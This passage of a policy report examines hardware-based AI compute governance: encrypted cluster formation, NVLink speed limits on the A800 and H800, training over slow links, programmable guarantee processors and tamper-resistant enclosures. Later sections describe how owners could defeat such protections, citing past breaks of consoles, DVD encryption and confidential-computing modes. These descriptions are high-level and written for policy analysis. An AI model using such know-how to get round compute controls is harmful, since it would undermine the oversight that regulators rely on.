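No single component can easily enforce a limit on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's CPU can detect only its own connections and that a network switch can detect only the devices attached to it. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the owner controls it. Encrypting the traffic avoids the problem, because a chip without the right key can't read the data that reaches it.

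Petrie and Aarne call their version encrypted cluster formation. It needs a guarantee processor on each chip's only route to the network, and works as follows:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in this plan and asks an outside authority for permission to send to them.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys. It can attach limits on bandwidth or time.
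4. The processor generates a random session key for encrypting its chip's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and sends it out.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key, check the approval if the rules require it, and start decrypting the data.

An owner with permission for 128 chips could plug in a 129th, but it would receive only scrambled data. In a decentralised version, each processor looks up the public keys in a local table. This version still protects the data from eavesdroppers, but no authority learns how large the cluster is.

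Each chip uses one session key for all its recipients, because chips often send the same data to many others. So an attacker who broke into one guarantee processor could read the traffic of every chip that sends to it, and could forge messages from those chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of their past messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries. Some network switches add up data as they pass it on, so they would need their own guarantee processors.

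Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 75 operations per byte, or roughly 3% of the chip's computing power, and dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt NVLink traffic, but the operator chooses which chips to group together. A regulator would need a version that doesn't let the operator choose.

### The A800 and H800

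The United States has already tried limiting link speed, in a much milder form. Its October 2022 export rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with total link speeds of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept nearly all of the original chips' speed at AI arithmetic.

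The Commerce Department concluded that the A800 and H800 offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. In October 2023 it replaced the link-speed test with simpler criteria based on a chip's computing performance and its performance per unit of area, so both chips needed licences too (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

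By then Chinese companies had bought many of them. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using software designed around the chip's slower links. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

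This experience counts against modest cuts in link speed, but it is a poor test of a fixed set, because an H800's owner could connect it to any number of others at 400 GB/s, 400 times the proposed limit outside a pod. Developers have trained models over connections slower than that limit, which is better evidence.

### Training over slow links

These developers mostly save traffic by letting each group train by itself for many steps before it averages its copy with the others, and by compressing the updates, for example by sending only the largest changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 work at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with comparable results. In the earlier example, this would turn 2 terabytes into 20 gigabytes, which a 1 GB/s link can carry in 20 seconds, the same time the unlimited pod took without these savings.

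Developers have now used such methods to train whole models. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from 2024, was trained on a trillion tokens using machines spread around the world. Its developers reported that the chips were busy 83% to 96% of the time, depending on how far apart they were. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model seven times as large, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join without permission. Its developers call it broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single clusters, but the models they compared it with date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind the 2026 frontier.

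*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run with weaker hardware. About 330 contributors, most of them using consumer GPUs at home or in offices, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, joining and leaving as they liked. Each held only one section of the model, so nobody had the complete weights. A fixed set that applied to data-centre chips would not have restricted most of this hardware.

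Splitting a model in this way also gets easier as the model grows. If a developer doubles the width of a layer, the arithmetic inside it roughly quadruples, while the intermediate results it passes on only double. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found this effect, and suggests that training over slow links may be further along than many researchers realise. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) compressed intermediate results by more than 95%. They report that models with billions of weights trained as quickly over links of 300 megabits per second (about 0.04 GB/s) as in a conventional cluster with links more than 300 times faster. They work for the company behind *Agora*, Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in such training.

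All of these runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a 72-billion-weight model on as many tokens would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half a percent of 10^26. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey that covers training over links slower than 10 gigabits per second (1.25 GB/s), cites one method for models of up to 100 billion weights.

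The number of model copies may be the harder limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 230 pods of 128 H100s, and averaging the copies' weights works less well as more copies train separately. In *SPICE* (2026), each copy exchanges a small part of its weights with many others, instead of a larger part with a few, and corrects later for what it left out. This improved quality when bandwidth was tight and reduced, but did not eliminate, the loss from adding copies. No one has publicly shown a frontier-sized run across hundreds of isolated pods. But a pod of 128 linked H100s is far better suited to such a run than a home computer, and relying on a 1 GB/s limit to stop a well-funded developer would be unwise.

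### How tight the limit would have to be

A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. The table shows how long a pod would take to send updates for the trillion-weight model, with and without hundredfold compression, and how much of its link's capacity it would use to deliver text answers at 1 MB/s.

| Limit for the whole pod | Full updates (2 TB) | Compressed updates (20 GB) | Share of the link used by text answers |
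|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.001% |
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes | 20 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 10% |

A limit of 10 MB/s would restore the original delay and still be fast enough for text. Developers could then compress further or average less often, so the limit might have to fall again. The rule would also need to specify whether it applies to a pod or to each chip in it. If every chip in a 128-chip pod could send 1 GB/s, the pod could send 128 GB/s, more than in the table's top row. Ansari found no published analysis of which limits would stop frontier training but allow other legitimate large-scale computing.

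A strict limit would affect lawful users first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that such a limit might allow inference with text but not with images or video. It could also slow the processing of long documents. A model first reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for every token, then uses them to write the answer, and many operators now run these two stages on separate groups of chips. For a typical 70-billion-weight model and a 10,000-token prompt, the stored results come to about 3 gigabytes. Sending them to another pod would take three seconds at 1 GB/s and more than five minutes at 10 MB/s. Weather forecasters and other scientists whose programs exchange data across hundreds of chips would face similar delays at every step.

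Larger models also need larger pods. The weights of the trillion-weight model alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and those of a model ten times the size would need 250, twice as many as the pod contains. Operators would have good reason to ask for larger pods, and every increase would give each pod more capacity for training.

Some training already fits within the limits. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Separate pods can generate the attempts and send them as text to the pod that updates the weights, though the generating pods need the updated weights from time to time. As developers use more of their computation this way, a limit aimed at the exchange of updates affects less of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total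 computation. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on clusters more than it weakens licences or location checks, which apply to each chip however it is connected.

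## What would a programmable guarantee processor add?

A link limit that prevents large training runs today may not prevent them in three years, because developers keep finding ways to send less data. If the limit is part of the silicon, a regulator can tighten it only on new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add a feature to all the leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers started on a change in January 2027, it would take full effect between 2030 and 2034. Regulators change their minds faster than that, as the US Commerce Department did when it dropped its link-speed test after a year.

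Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would avoid this delay by putting the rules in software. The permanent hardware would let a small programmable computer, the guarantee processor, monitor and block the AI chip's traffic. Authorised parties could then replace the rules on chips already in use.

### The parts and why they are separate

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure surrounds both, along with the chip's memory. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can disable the chip, though it is uncertain how well the enclosure would resist a skilled attacker. The processor's design and firmware are open source, so an owner could compile an update from the published code and see exactly what it does.

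Nvidia's GPUs already contain small control processors that could do some of this work. A separate processor is easier for outsiders to audit because it is smaller and simpler, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. It can also treat the AI chip as a black box, so in principle the same design could work beside an AMD or Huawei chip.

But a smuggler could intercept AI chips before anyone installs their guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each chip cryptographically with its guarantee processor, so that the chip won't run without it. To guard against a back door in the guarantee processor, they suggest installing three from different manufacturers and having them vote on each decision.

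### What passes through the interlock

An interlock is a component on the only route into and out of the AI chip. With the guarantee processor in that position, a typical exchange would go like this:

1. Encrypted data arrives from another chip. The guarantee processor decrypts it and confirms that it came from another guarantee processor and that nobody altered it on the way.
2. The guarantee processor reads the log attached to the data, such as the count of the computation that went into it.
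3. It compares the next operation with the current rules and lets the AI chip start only if they allow it.
4. The AI chip computes. Meanwhile, the guarantee processor collects readings such as power draw and may inspect samples of the chip's memory.
5. The result waits in a buffer. The guarantee processor checks who is due to receive it, encrypts it for them, attaches a signed log and releases it.

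Suppose the rules limit a model to 10^26 FLOP. A chip holds a result that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and receives another, from a separate group of chips, that took 5 × 10^25. Combining them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the guarantee processor blocks the combination. The chip is undamaged, and its owner can still use the two results separately. For a more serious violation, the guarantee processor could cut off the chip's communications or reduce its power.

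The guarantee processor can't directly observe the arithmetic inside the chip. Even without relying on anything the chip reports, it still has the inputs, the outputs and its own clock's measurement of how long the work took.

The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is heavier closer to the chip's cores. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne calculate, from published speeds rather than measurements, that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. Their rough guess is that buyers would normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or about 5% if regulations required it.

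### Using the network card instead

A network card connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware, handle up to 100 GB/s, and can read a GPU's memory directly. Operators can replace them. Amazon installs its own cards in some Nvidia systems and uses cards of this kind to keep its cloud customers' machines separate. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising place for an outside team to build a guarantee processor.

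The table compares it with the other options they discuss.

| Location | What it can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New processor on the AI chip's only route to the outside | All traffic in and out | Needs a new design and the chip maker's help |
| Network card | Traffic on the data-centre network, plus direct reads of GPU memory | Misses NVLink traffic, and an owner might fake the memory reads |
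| Control processors already on the GPU | Nearly everything inside the GPU | The GPU maker must sign the firmware, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Server management module | Power and other readings from the board | Not on the main data route, so an owner can fake its readings more easily |

Missing the NVLink traffic is a gap, because the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 system exchange data over NVLink without using the network cards. But a frontier run needs far more than 72 chips, so it has to use the network at some point. Practical obstacles may matter more. Large cloud companies have their own network protocols and custom hardware, which would be expensive to replace. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked other devices from reading the GPU's memory.

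### Changing the rules on chips already sold

Phones and laptops accept a firmware update if the manufacturer has signed it. A guarantee processor could require signatures from several parties, in what cryptographers call a k-of-n scheme. Choosing those parties is a political question. In a three-of-five scheme, the processor computes the hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of five authorised parties, and installs the update once three different parties have signed.

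The number of signatures an update needs could depend on what it changes. Moving a FLOP limit within an agreed range might need a simple majority of signers, while replacing the whole firmware might need a larger majority. An update could also change the list of signers, so a scheme that began with one government could later include others without new hardware.

The owner could decline to install an update. That doesn't matter if the chip is only supposed to produce evidence, because each signed statement identifies the rules in force. To enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne would use renewable licences that specify the oldest firmware version allowed, so an owner could ignore a new rule only until the current licence expired.

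### What the owner must be able to trust

In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, divided control between the owner and the authority. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never secretly expose or alter their data, whatever firmware updates come later. The authority controls only whether a particular computation can run, and it should keep that control even if a foreign government helps the owner. The authority would also have to publish its rules, so it could not have a secret way to shut down someone's chips.

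Dalrymple also requires every function to work at a site with no outgoing connection. New rules would arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A location check could also work this way, with satellites broadcasting signed signals that the site picks up by antenna. He wants authorities to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so they can respond to an emergency.

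*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote two months later, concludes that the full version is probably infeasible at first. To protect the owner against every future update, the chip would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change. Its designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply them, and they could not fix mistakes later. Early devices would probably also need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns each device and where it is.

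*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore suggests that the best way to preserve the spirit of the idea is to use the devices for verification, without forced updates. Owners would choose what evidence to send, although a government could still require them to send it. Owners could also lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that they had done so. Rival companies or countries could each agree to do this if the others did.

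### One rule from start to finish

Suppose governments agree that chips may run a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if it scored below a set limit on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The flexHEG reports describe the necessary mechanisms, which could fit together as follows:

1. The authorised parties sign a rule set containing the FLOP threshold, the hash of the test and the maximum score. The guarantee processors install it.
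2. A developer trains a model on flexHEG chips. The logs show that it took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the guarantee processors release the weights only in encrypted form, which only other guarantee processors can read.
3. The developer declares which model it wants to test by giving the hash of its weights. The evaluator sends the questions, also encrypted. The guarantee processors decrypt both and check that their hashes match the declared ones.
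4. The AI chips run the test. The guarantee processors record the operations and recompute a sample of them, to confirm that the answers came from those weights.
5. If the score is below the limit, the guarantee processors sign a certificate containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the word "passed".
6. When a customer loads the model, the guarantee processors on the customer's chips hash the weights and look for a valid certificate. If there isn't one, they don't pass the weights to the AI chips.

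Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each guarantee processor would check its own part of the weights against a signed list of hashes. If the developer changed the weights after the test, the hashes would change, and the model would need a new certificate.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't use them to train the model to fail. The customer and the governments learn only that the model passed. Keeping the exact score secret also protects the developer, because a hostile evaluator could write a scoring program that hid pieces of the weights in the score. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has used existing confidential-computing hardware to prototype tests that keep both sides' secrets.

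The weak point is the test, because a developer could train a model to do badly on this kind of question without having seen the exact wording. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a very difficult open problem. A developer could also build a system from several smaller models, each below the FLOP threshold, and pass text between them, though this would probably make the system less capable. Rules of this kind also can't depend on the user's intentions, because a chip searching software for security flaws does the same computation whether its owner plans to repair them or exploit them.

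### Three ways to check the work

Step 4 assumes that the guarantee processor can determine what the AI chip computed. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this automatically, which place different requirements on developers.

The least demanding approach is to scan developers' unmodified work for signs of forbidden activity, as the power and telemetry detectors described earlier do. The guarantee processor could also scan the code. False alarms and disguised work would remain a problem. A developer who set off a false alarm and didn't want to reveal the real work could try to trigger the same alarm with a harmless example. If the processor keeps its logs, a better detector could search them years later, which might deter violations.

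The second approach has developers declare a compute graph, a list of each operation and the data it uses. One entry might show that the chip multiplies block A by block B and stores the result in block C. A developer can declare the whole graph in advance only if the program always follows the same steps. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 don't, because the parts of the model they use depend on the token. For these, the software would declare each operation as it happened.

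The guarantee processor would then recompute a random sample of operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it the computing power of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the total. If it could recheck one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 99.5% chance of being caught. It could check for exact matches only if it reproduced the GPU's rounding, as Cankaya's emulator did for two parts of a small model.

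The records would add up quickly across a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne assume each chip produces ten entries per second of about 1 kilobyte each, so 100,000 chips would produce 1 gigabyte every second, or 86 terabytes a day. The guarantee processors would have to summarise the graph together, without storing all of it in one place. Developers would need software that writes the declarations for them. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, can already produce some graphs of this kind.

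The third approach gives developers access to the chip only through an approved framework, a set of programming tools that leaves out forbidden operations. If developers must specify the model's size before training starts, a limit on size is easy to enforce. This largely avoids false alarms, but developers would have to rewrite their code and could do only what the framework allowed. Adapting PyTorch would save effort, but its designers did not build it to resist attacks by its own users.

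Petrie and Aarne recommend focusing ambitious research on declarations made as the program runs, because these reveal less than a manual audit, are harder to fool than scanning and restrict developers less than a framework. They expect the description language, checking system and translation tools to take about 24 person-years, and suggest using simpler methods in the meantime.

### Prototypes, money and open problems

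In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way. It used off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software, and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, the prototype that monitors power use also existed. A year later, Ansari still rated claims signed by guarantee processors as needing research and development.

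In the largest documented funding round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million in grants (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The company Earendil was due to receive $1.34 million for two projects, one on security layers and one on standards. Amodo Design was due $1.23 million, the University of Southern California $512,000 and the company TamperSec $461,000. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, commissioned the 2025 reports.

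Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated in April 2025 that deployment would take two to four years even if the parts fitted easily into existing data centres.

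Petrie and colleagues ended their 2024 report with eleven open questions. The 2025 work sketched answers to some, including how to count computation across many chips and whether a simpler version could arrive sooner. Several of the others concern hardware. One is how to build an enclosure that lets out enough heat, since a chip producing 700 watts under a copper lid 2 centimetres thick would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the lid. Others are how secure the best existing enclosures are, which type of memory could permanently disable a chip after tampering, and how to pair the guarantee processor with the AI chip.

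Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure once it is sealed. If several chips share an enclosure, operators would need spares inside it or a repair procedure that a cheater couldn't use to hide tampering.

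Petrie and colleagues also asked how to convince each party that the others' devices contain no back doors, and what would happen if someone stole or deleted a signing key or if the authorities approved a faulty firmware update. They had not found a way for chips to recover from a bad update without giving attackers a way around the rules.

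## Can these protections withstand an owner who has the chip in hand?

The licence meter, the attestation key and the guarantee processor would all sit inside a machine owned by the person they restrict. Most chip security protects the owner from thieves, hackers or other customers, so the owner has no reason to attack it. An owner who wants to escape a rule can take the chip to a laboratory, ruin a few while practising, and wait years for better tools. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. Chip makers use similar equipment to find out why chips fail, so the industry has its own reasons to keep improving it.

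The reward for breaking these protections is also unusually large. An H100 has typically sold for about $30,000, so an owner who unlocked 10,000 of them would gain roughly $300 million worth of usable hardware.

### One chip at a time, or every chip at once

If a laboratory needed a day with an ion beam to disable the licence check on one chip, 10,000 chips would take one machine 27 years. A government that bought 100 machines could finish in 100 days, if it found enough skilled operators and ruined few chips. At a day per chip, Ansari seems right that such attacks are implausibly expensive on this scale, except for a very high-priority project.

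The cost per chip falls sharply if the attack reveals a secret that all the chips share or a mistake in code that they all run. The laboratory then has to succeed only once, and other owners might need only to download a program. Designers can limit this danger by giving every chip its own secrets, but chips of one model still share their circuits, read-only startup code and firmware. A stolen signing key would also unlock every chip, however well the chips themselves resisted attack.

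Many attacks fall between these extremes. A researcher spends months finding a method that technicians can then repeat on each device with a cheap kit. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Workers had to handle each card individually, but the job was routine enough for a factory. The time and skill needed per chip therefore matter more than whether an attack is physical.

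The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing confidential data, such as a model's weights, might require breaking into only one device, whereas escaping a licence might mean modifying thousands or millions.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage from a successful attack. Chip makers could vary the design of the security features, so that any one attack would work on only a fraction of chips. They could also rely on the short working life of AI chips, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years. If each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to find new ones.

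### Seals, casings and keys made from the casing

O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not all. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered with it, and a tamper-responsive device responds automatically, for example by erasing its keys.

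Seals are the simplest tamper-evident devices. An inspector might paint glitter varnish over a screw, photograph the random pattern, and check a year later that it still matches. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres already have cameras. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips.

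A tamper-responsive enclosure contains sensors, which commonly include a long, winding conductor running through the walls. The enclosure measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage or sudden temperature changes. A newer method fills the casing with radio waves and detects changes in how they travel, although Petrie and Aarne know only of tests with metal probes.

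The right response depends on what the enclosure is for. To protect secret data, it has to erase the data and the keys. To stop an owner from running the chip without restrictions, it has to disable the chip permanently before the owner can disable the sensors. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this:

- Capacitors can send a destructive voltage through the chip. A manufacturer could add these to existing boards.
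- Antifuses, spread through the chip in the thousands or millions, can change permanently into a pattern that prevents the chip from working. This requires a new chip design.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, can destroy the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

The sensors also need power while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or a continuous power supply during shipping, much as some goods are kept refrigerated.

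A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a chip without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If those differences are in a conductive mesh inside the casing, drilling a hole changes the mesh, so the device can no longer derive the key and any firmware or calibration settings encrypted with it become useless.

Petrie and Aarne describe several limits to this method. Measuring the mesh can take seconds, so the device needs faster sensors to catch a break-in while the device is running. The key passes through the chip's wires when the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Most seriously, an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could load it onto every captured chip of that type. A single rogue employee at the chip maker could leak that copy, and the defence would then fail on all of those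 chips, even though it differs from chip to chip.

### What the FIPS levels promise

Banks and governments already buy tamper-responsive devices called hardware security modules, which hold keys for tasks such as checking card PINs. The US standard FIPS 140 grades such devices. Its physical requirements rise through four levels:

| Level | Main physical requirement | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
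| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No deliberate physical attack |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show interference | Secret opening, if someone later inspects the device |
| 3 | A strong casing that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover | Opening the device to reach the keys |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once | Drilling and probing, as well as abnormal voltage or temperature |

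These levels specify design features and tests, not the budget an attacker would need. Petrie and Aarne found four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers disclose little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

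In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted a key from the IBM 4758 module without opening its casing. The hardware had the highest FIPS rating, but they exploited a flaw in the software that banks used with it. A guarantee processor in a perfect enclosure would have the same weakness if its firmware contained a mistake.

### A kilowatt inside a sealed box

A hardware security module typically uses tens of watts, so its maker can wrap it in mesh and resin. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. The earlier calculation gave a 42°C rise for a 700-watt chip under a thick copper lid. Under the same lid, a B200 of equal area would run about 72°C hotter than the lid's outer surface.

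Engineers can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer then has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If they put the cooler inside the enclosure, they have to get the heat out without letting a probe in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which has no straight path through it, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the wall.

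Small enclosures are easier to keep sealed because they need fewer repairs. If one chip in 20 fails each year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 66% chance of getting through a year without a failure, while one with 72 chips, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, has a 2.5% chance. Over four years the rack would lose about 13 chips, so its maker would have to seal in that many spares or let someone open it. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and a dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

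Larger enclosures are quicker to design, however, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. A box the size of a standard server tray or rack could work with several chip models, and in the extreme case the enclosure is the whole data centre. An attacker who opened one would gain access to all the chips inside.

False alarms are expensive if an enclosure responds to suspected tampering by destroying its chip. If a cluster had 100,000 chips in separate enclosures, and each enclosure raised a false alarm once a century on average, the cluster would lose about 1,000 chips a year. At $30,000 each, that is $30 million a year, not counting interrupted training runs. A milder response, such as erasing keys that the manufacturer could reinstall, would cost less but might let a cheater get a chip repaired after tampering with it.

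AI developers have their own reason to pay for some of this work, because they fear that spies will steal their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for resisting state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection around an AI chip's cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation, and warns that such features take years to develop. The same protection might serve a regulator, although an owner evading a licence, unlike a developer guarding its own models, would not want it to work.

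### Inspection as in nuclear safeguards

Ansari's standard against states is tamper-evidence, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency uses seals, cameras, records and visits to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, in time for other countries to react, rather than to make reactors impossible to misuse.

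This approach suits AI chips in one respect, because a large training run needs many of them. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. If an owner tampers with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If inspectors recognize an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching the owner falls to 78%, but they can raise it by sampling more chips.

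Inspecting a sample of chips works poorly against an owner who needs to alter only a few. If the owner has tampered with ten, the same inspection has a 3% chance of including at least one of them. Tamper-evidence is therefore a reasonable defence against hidden training runs, but a weak one against an attack whose result the owner can copy to other chips.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, and would develop it first. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the results would be ready to use in one to three years. They expect intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help detect tampering. A company that alters many chips has to involve many employees, which makes the tampering harder to hide. But dozens of people took part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and it stayed secret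 for years.

They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement whose imperfect verification still made cheating more costly. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

Inspection also can't stop a country that no longer cares about being caught. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras at its Yongbyon reactor site and expelled the inspectors. The broken seals gave other governments warning but did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure has to disable the chip to enforce a promise about the future against an owner who openly breaks that promise.

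### The record so far

No government has tested a licensing scheme for AI chips against a determined owner. But companies have sold many other devices that restrict what their owners can do, and attackers have spent decades trying to break them. The table gives the time from each device's first sale to its first serious public break. Attackers may have broken some devices earlier and kept it secret.

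| Protection | How long it held | Who beat it | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption, 1996 | About three years | Hobbyist programmers | Lawsuits |
| HDCP video-link encryption, 2000 | About ten years | Unknown; academics had described the weakness in 2001 | Threat of lawsuits; different cryptography in later versions |
| Microsoft Xbox, 2001 | About six months | A graduate student | Changed start-up code in new consoles |
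| Sony PlayStation 3, 2006 | About four years | Independent hackers | Lawsuits and updated firmware |
| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | About a year | Independent researchers | Corrected chips in new consoles |
| Microsoft Xbox One, 2013 | About 12 years | A specialist using voltage disturbances | Production had already ended |
| Nvidia mining limiter, 2021 | Three weeks, then about 14 months for a full break | Nvidia's own mistake, then mining-software developers | Withdrew the faulty driver; revised the limiter |
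| AMD's protected virtual machines, 2021 | Under three years | University researchers | Patches for software flaws; none planned for a 2025 physical attack |
| Intel's protected virtual machines, 2023 | About two years until key extraction | University researchers with cheap parts | Physical attacks out of scope |
| Nvidia H100 confidential mode, 2023 | About two years | The same researchers, through the CPU | Physical attacks were already out of scope |

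DVD encryption and HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen, each failed for every device at once. Makers of DVD players received keys that could unlock any disc, and the maker of one software player protected its key poorly. Hobbyists used that key to write a program that could copy discs, and researchers soon found that the encryption was weak enough to break without any player's key. HDCP derived every device's keys from one secret master key. Academics warned in 2001 that anyone who collected the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the master key, and in 2010 someone published it.

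### Why one console lasted longer

Games consoles resemble licensed AI chips more closely, because a player has to unlock each machine. A student broke the original Xbox's security by reading a secret key as it travelled between two chips. Every Xbox of that version used the same key, so extracting it once in a laboratory exposed them all. The PlayStation 3 used ECDSA signatures, which need a new random number for each signature. Sony reused the same number, which let hackers calculate its private key without opening a console.

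The Nintendo Switch used an Nvidia processor with a flaw in its read-only boot code. Nintendo could not repair the more than 15 million consoles it had already sold, because nobody can rewrite that code. The H100's root of trust also begins in read-only code, so a similar flaw there would last as long as the chips.

The Xbox One had a better record. Microsoft gave each console its own secrets and designed the main chip to treat everything outside it, including the memory and the hard drive, as untrusted. It also let hobbyists run their own programs in a separate mode, so they had less reason to attack. Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security, said in a 2019 talk that Microsoft wanted a physical attack to cost a player more than about ten games, or $600. In early 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that precisely timed voltage disturbances could defeat the start-up checks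 on the original model, though an attacker has to do this on each console.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that restrict what their owners can compute. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers during a shortage. It said that a secure check between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

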